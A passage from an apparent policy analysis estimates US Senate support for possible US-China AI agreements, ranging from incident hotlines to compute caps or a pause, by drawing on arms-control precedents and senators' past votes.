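Hawks can also point out that Washington has rarely made a treaty violator stop, and that China can retaliate more effectively than the Soviet Union could. American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, and China's suspension of its export controls on them expires on 10 January 2027. If Washington penalised China for an AI violation, China could cut off supplies to American factories. Cotton and Schumer could both ask whether a president who hesitates over chip sales during a trade truce would end the truce because analysts had moderate confidence that China was hiding a data centre.

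A penalty that doesn't depend on the president's resolve could help persuade hawks to accept a partly verified agreement. The Iran deal let any of the main participants bring back United Nations sanctions without facing a veto, and Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. An AI agreement could similarly provide that American limits lapse, and chip sales stop, unless the president certifies every few months that China is complying. Hawks would like that provision, but it would give China less reason to rely on the agreement and would let a president hostile to the agreement end it by withholding the certification.

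### Which agreements look acceptable

The estimates in this table are inferred from the earlier votes and the senators' statements. All but the first, which needs no vote, assume that Trump signs the agreement and sends it to the Senate elected in 2026.

| Agreement | Closest precedent | Probable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | Cold War hotline | Hawks would let it stand |
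| Human approval of major military operations | Moscow Treaty | More than 67 votes, despite almost no verification |
| Common standards for testing models before release | Chemical Weapons Convention | Perhaps 60 votes for a law, if each country tests its own companies' models |
| High compute cap, with chip tracking and existing chip controls kept | START II | About even odds of 67 votes |
| Low compute cap, or a pause | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Well short of 67 votes |

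A ban on letting AI start major military operations would be almost impossible to verify, but it would probably pass because American commanders do not want to hand that decision to AI anyway. An agreement that let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories could lose votes. Republicans demanded search warrants for foreign inspections in the 1997 debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a company's model weights are easier to steal than a chemical formula.

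The Senate's response to the high cap is the hardest to predict. A high cap would be much easier to verify than a low one, and Trump could pair it with Cotton's tracking bill. Most Republicans would probably follow Trump, and Lankford and Daines have at least supported talks. But a cap high enough to cost American companies little would also do little to restrain China, and Democrats such as Van Hollen might call it flimsy, as John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty even though he voted for it.

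Under a low cap or a pause, hawks would have to give up something they think the country needs, and American intelligence could not fully verify compliance. The Senate rejected the test ban under the same conditions. Trump's support would win over some Republicans, perhaps 10 to 20 of the 44, but several Democrats would share Blumenthal's doubts. A serious accident with an American model could change this forecast more than any improvement in monitoring, because it would raise $S$ for senators who now put it near zero. An accident or attack involving a Chinese model might make them less willing to accept limits, by persuading them that the United States had to stay ahead.
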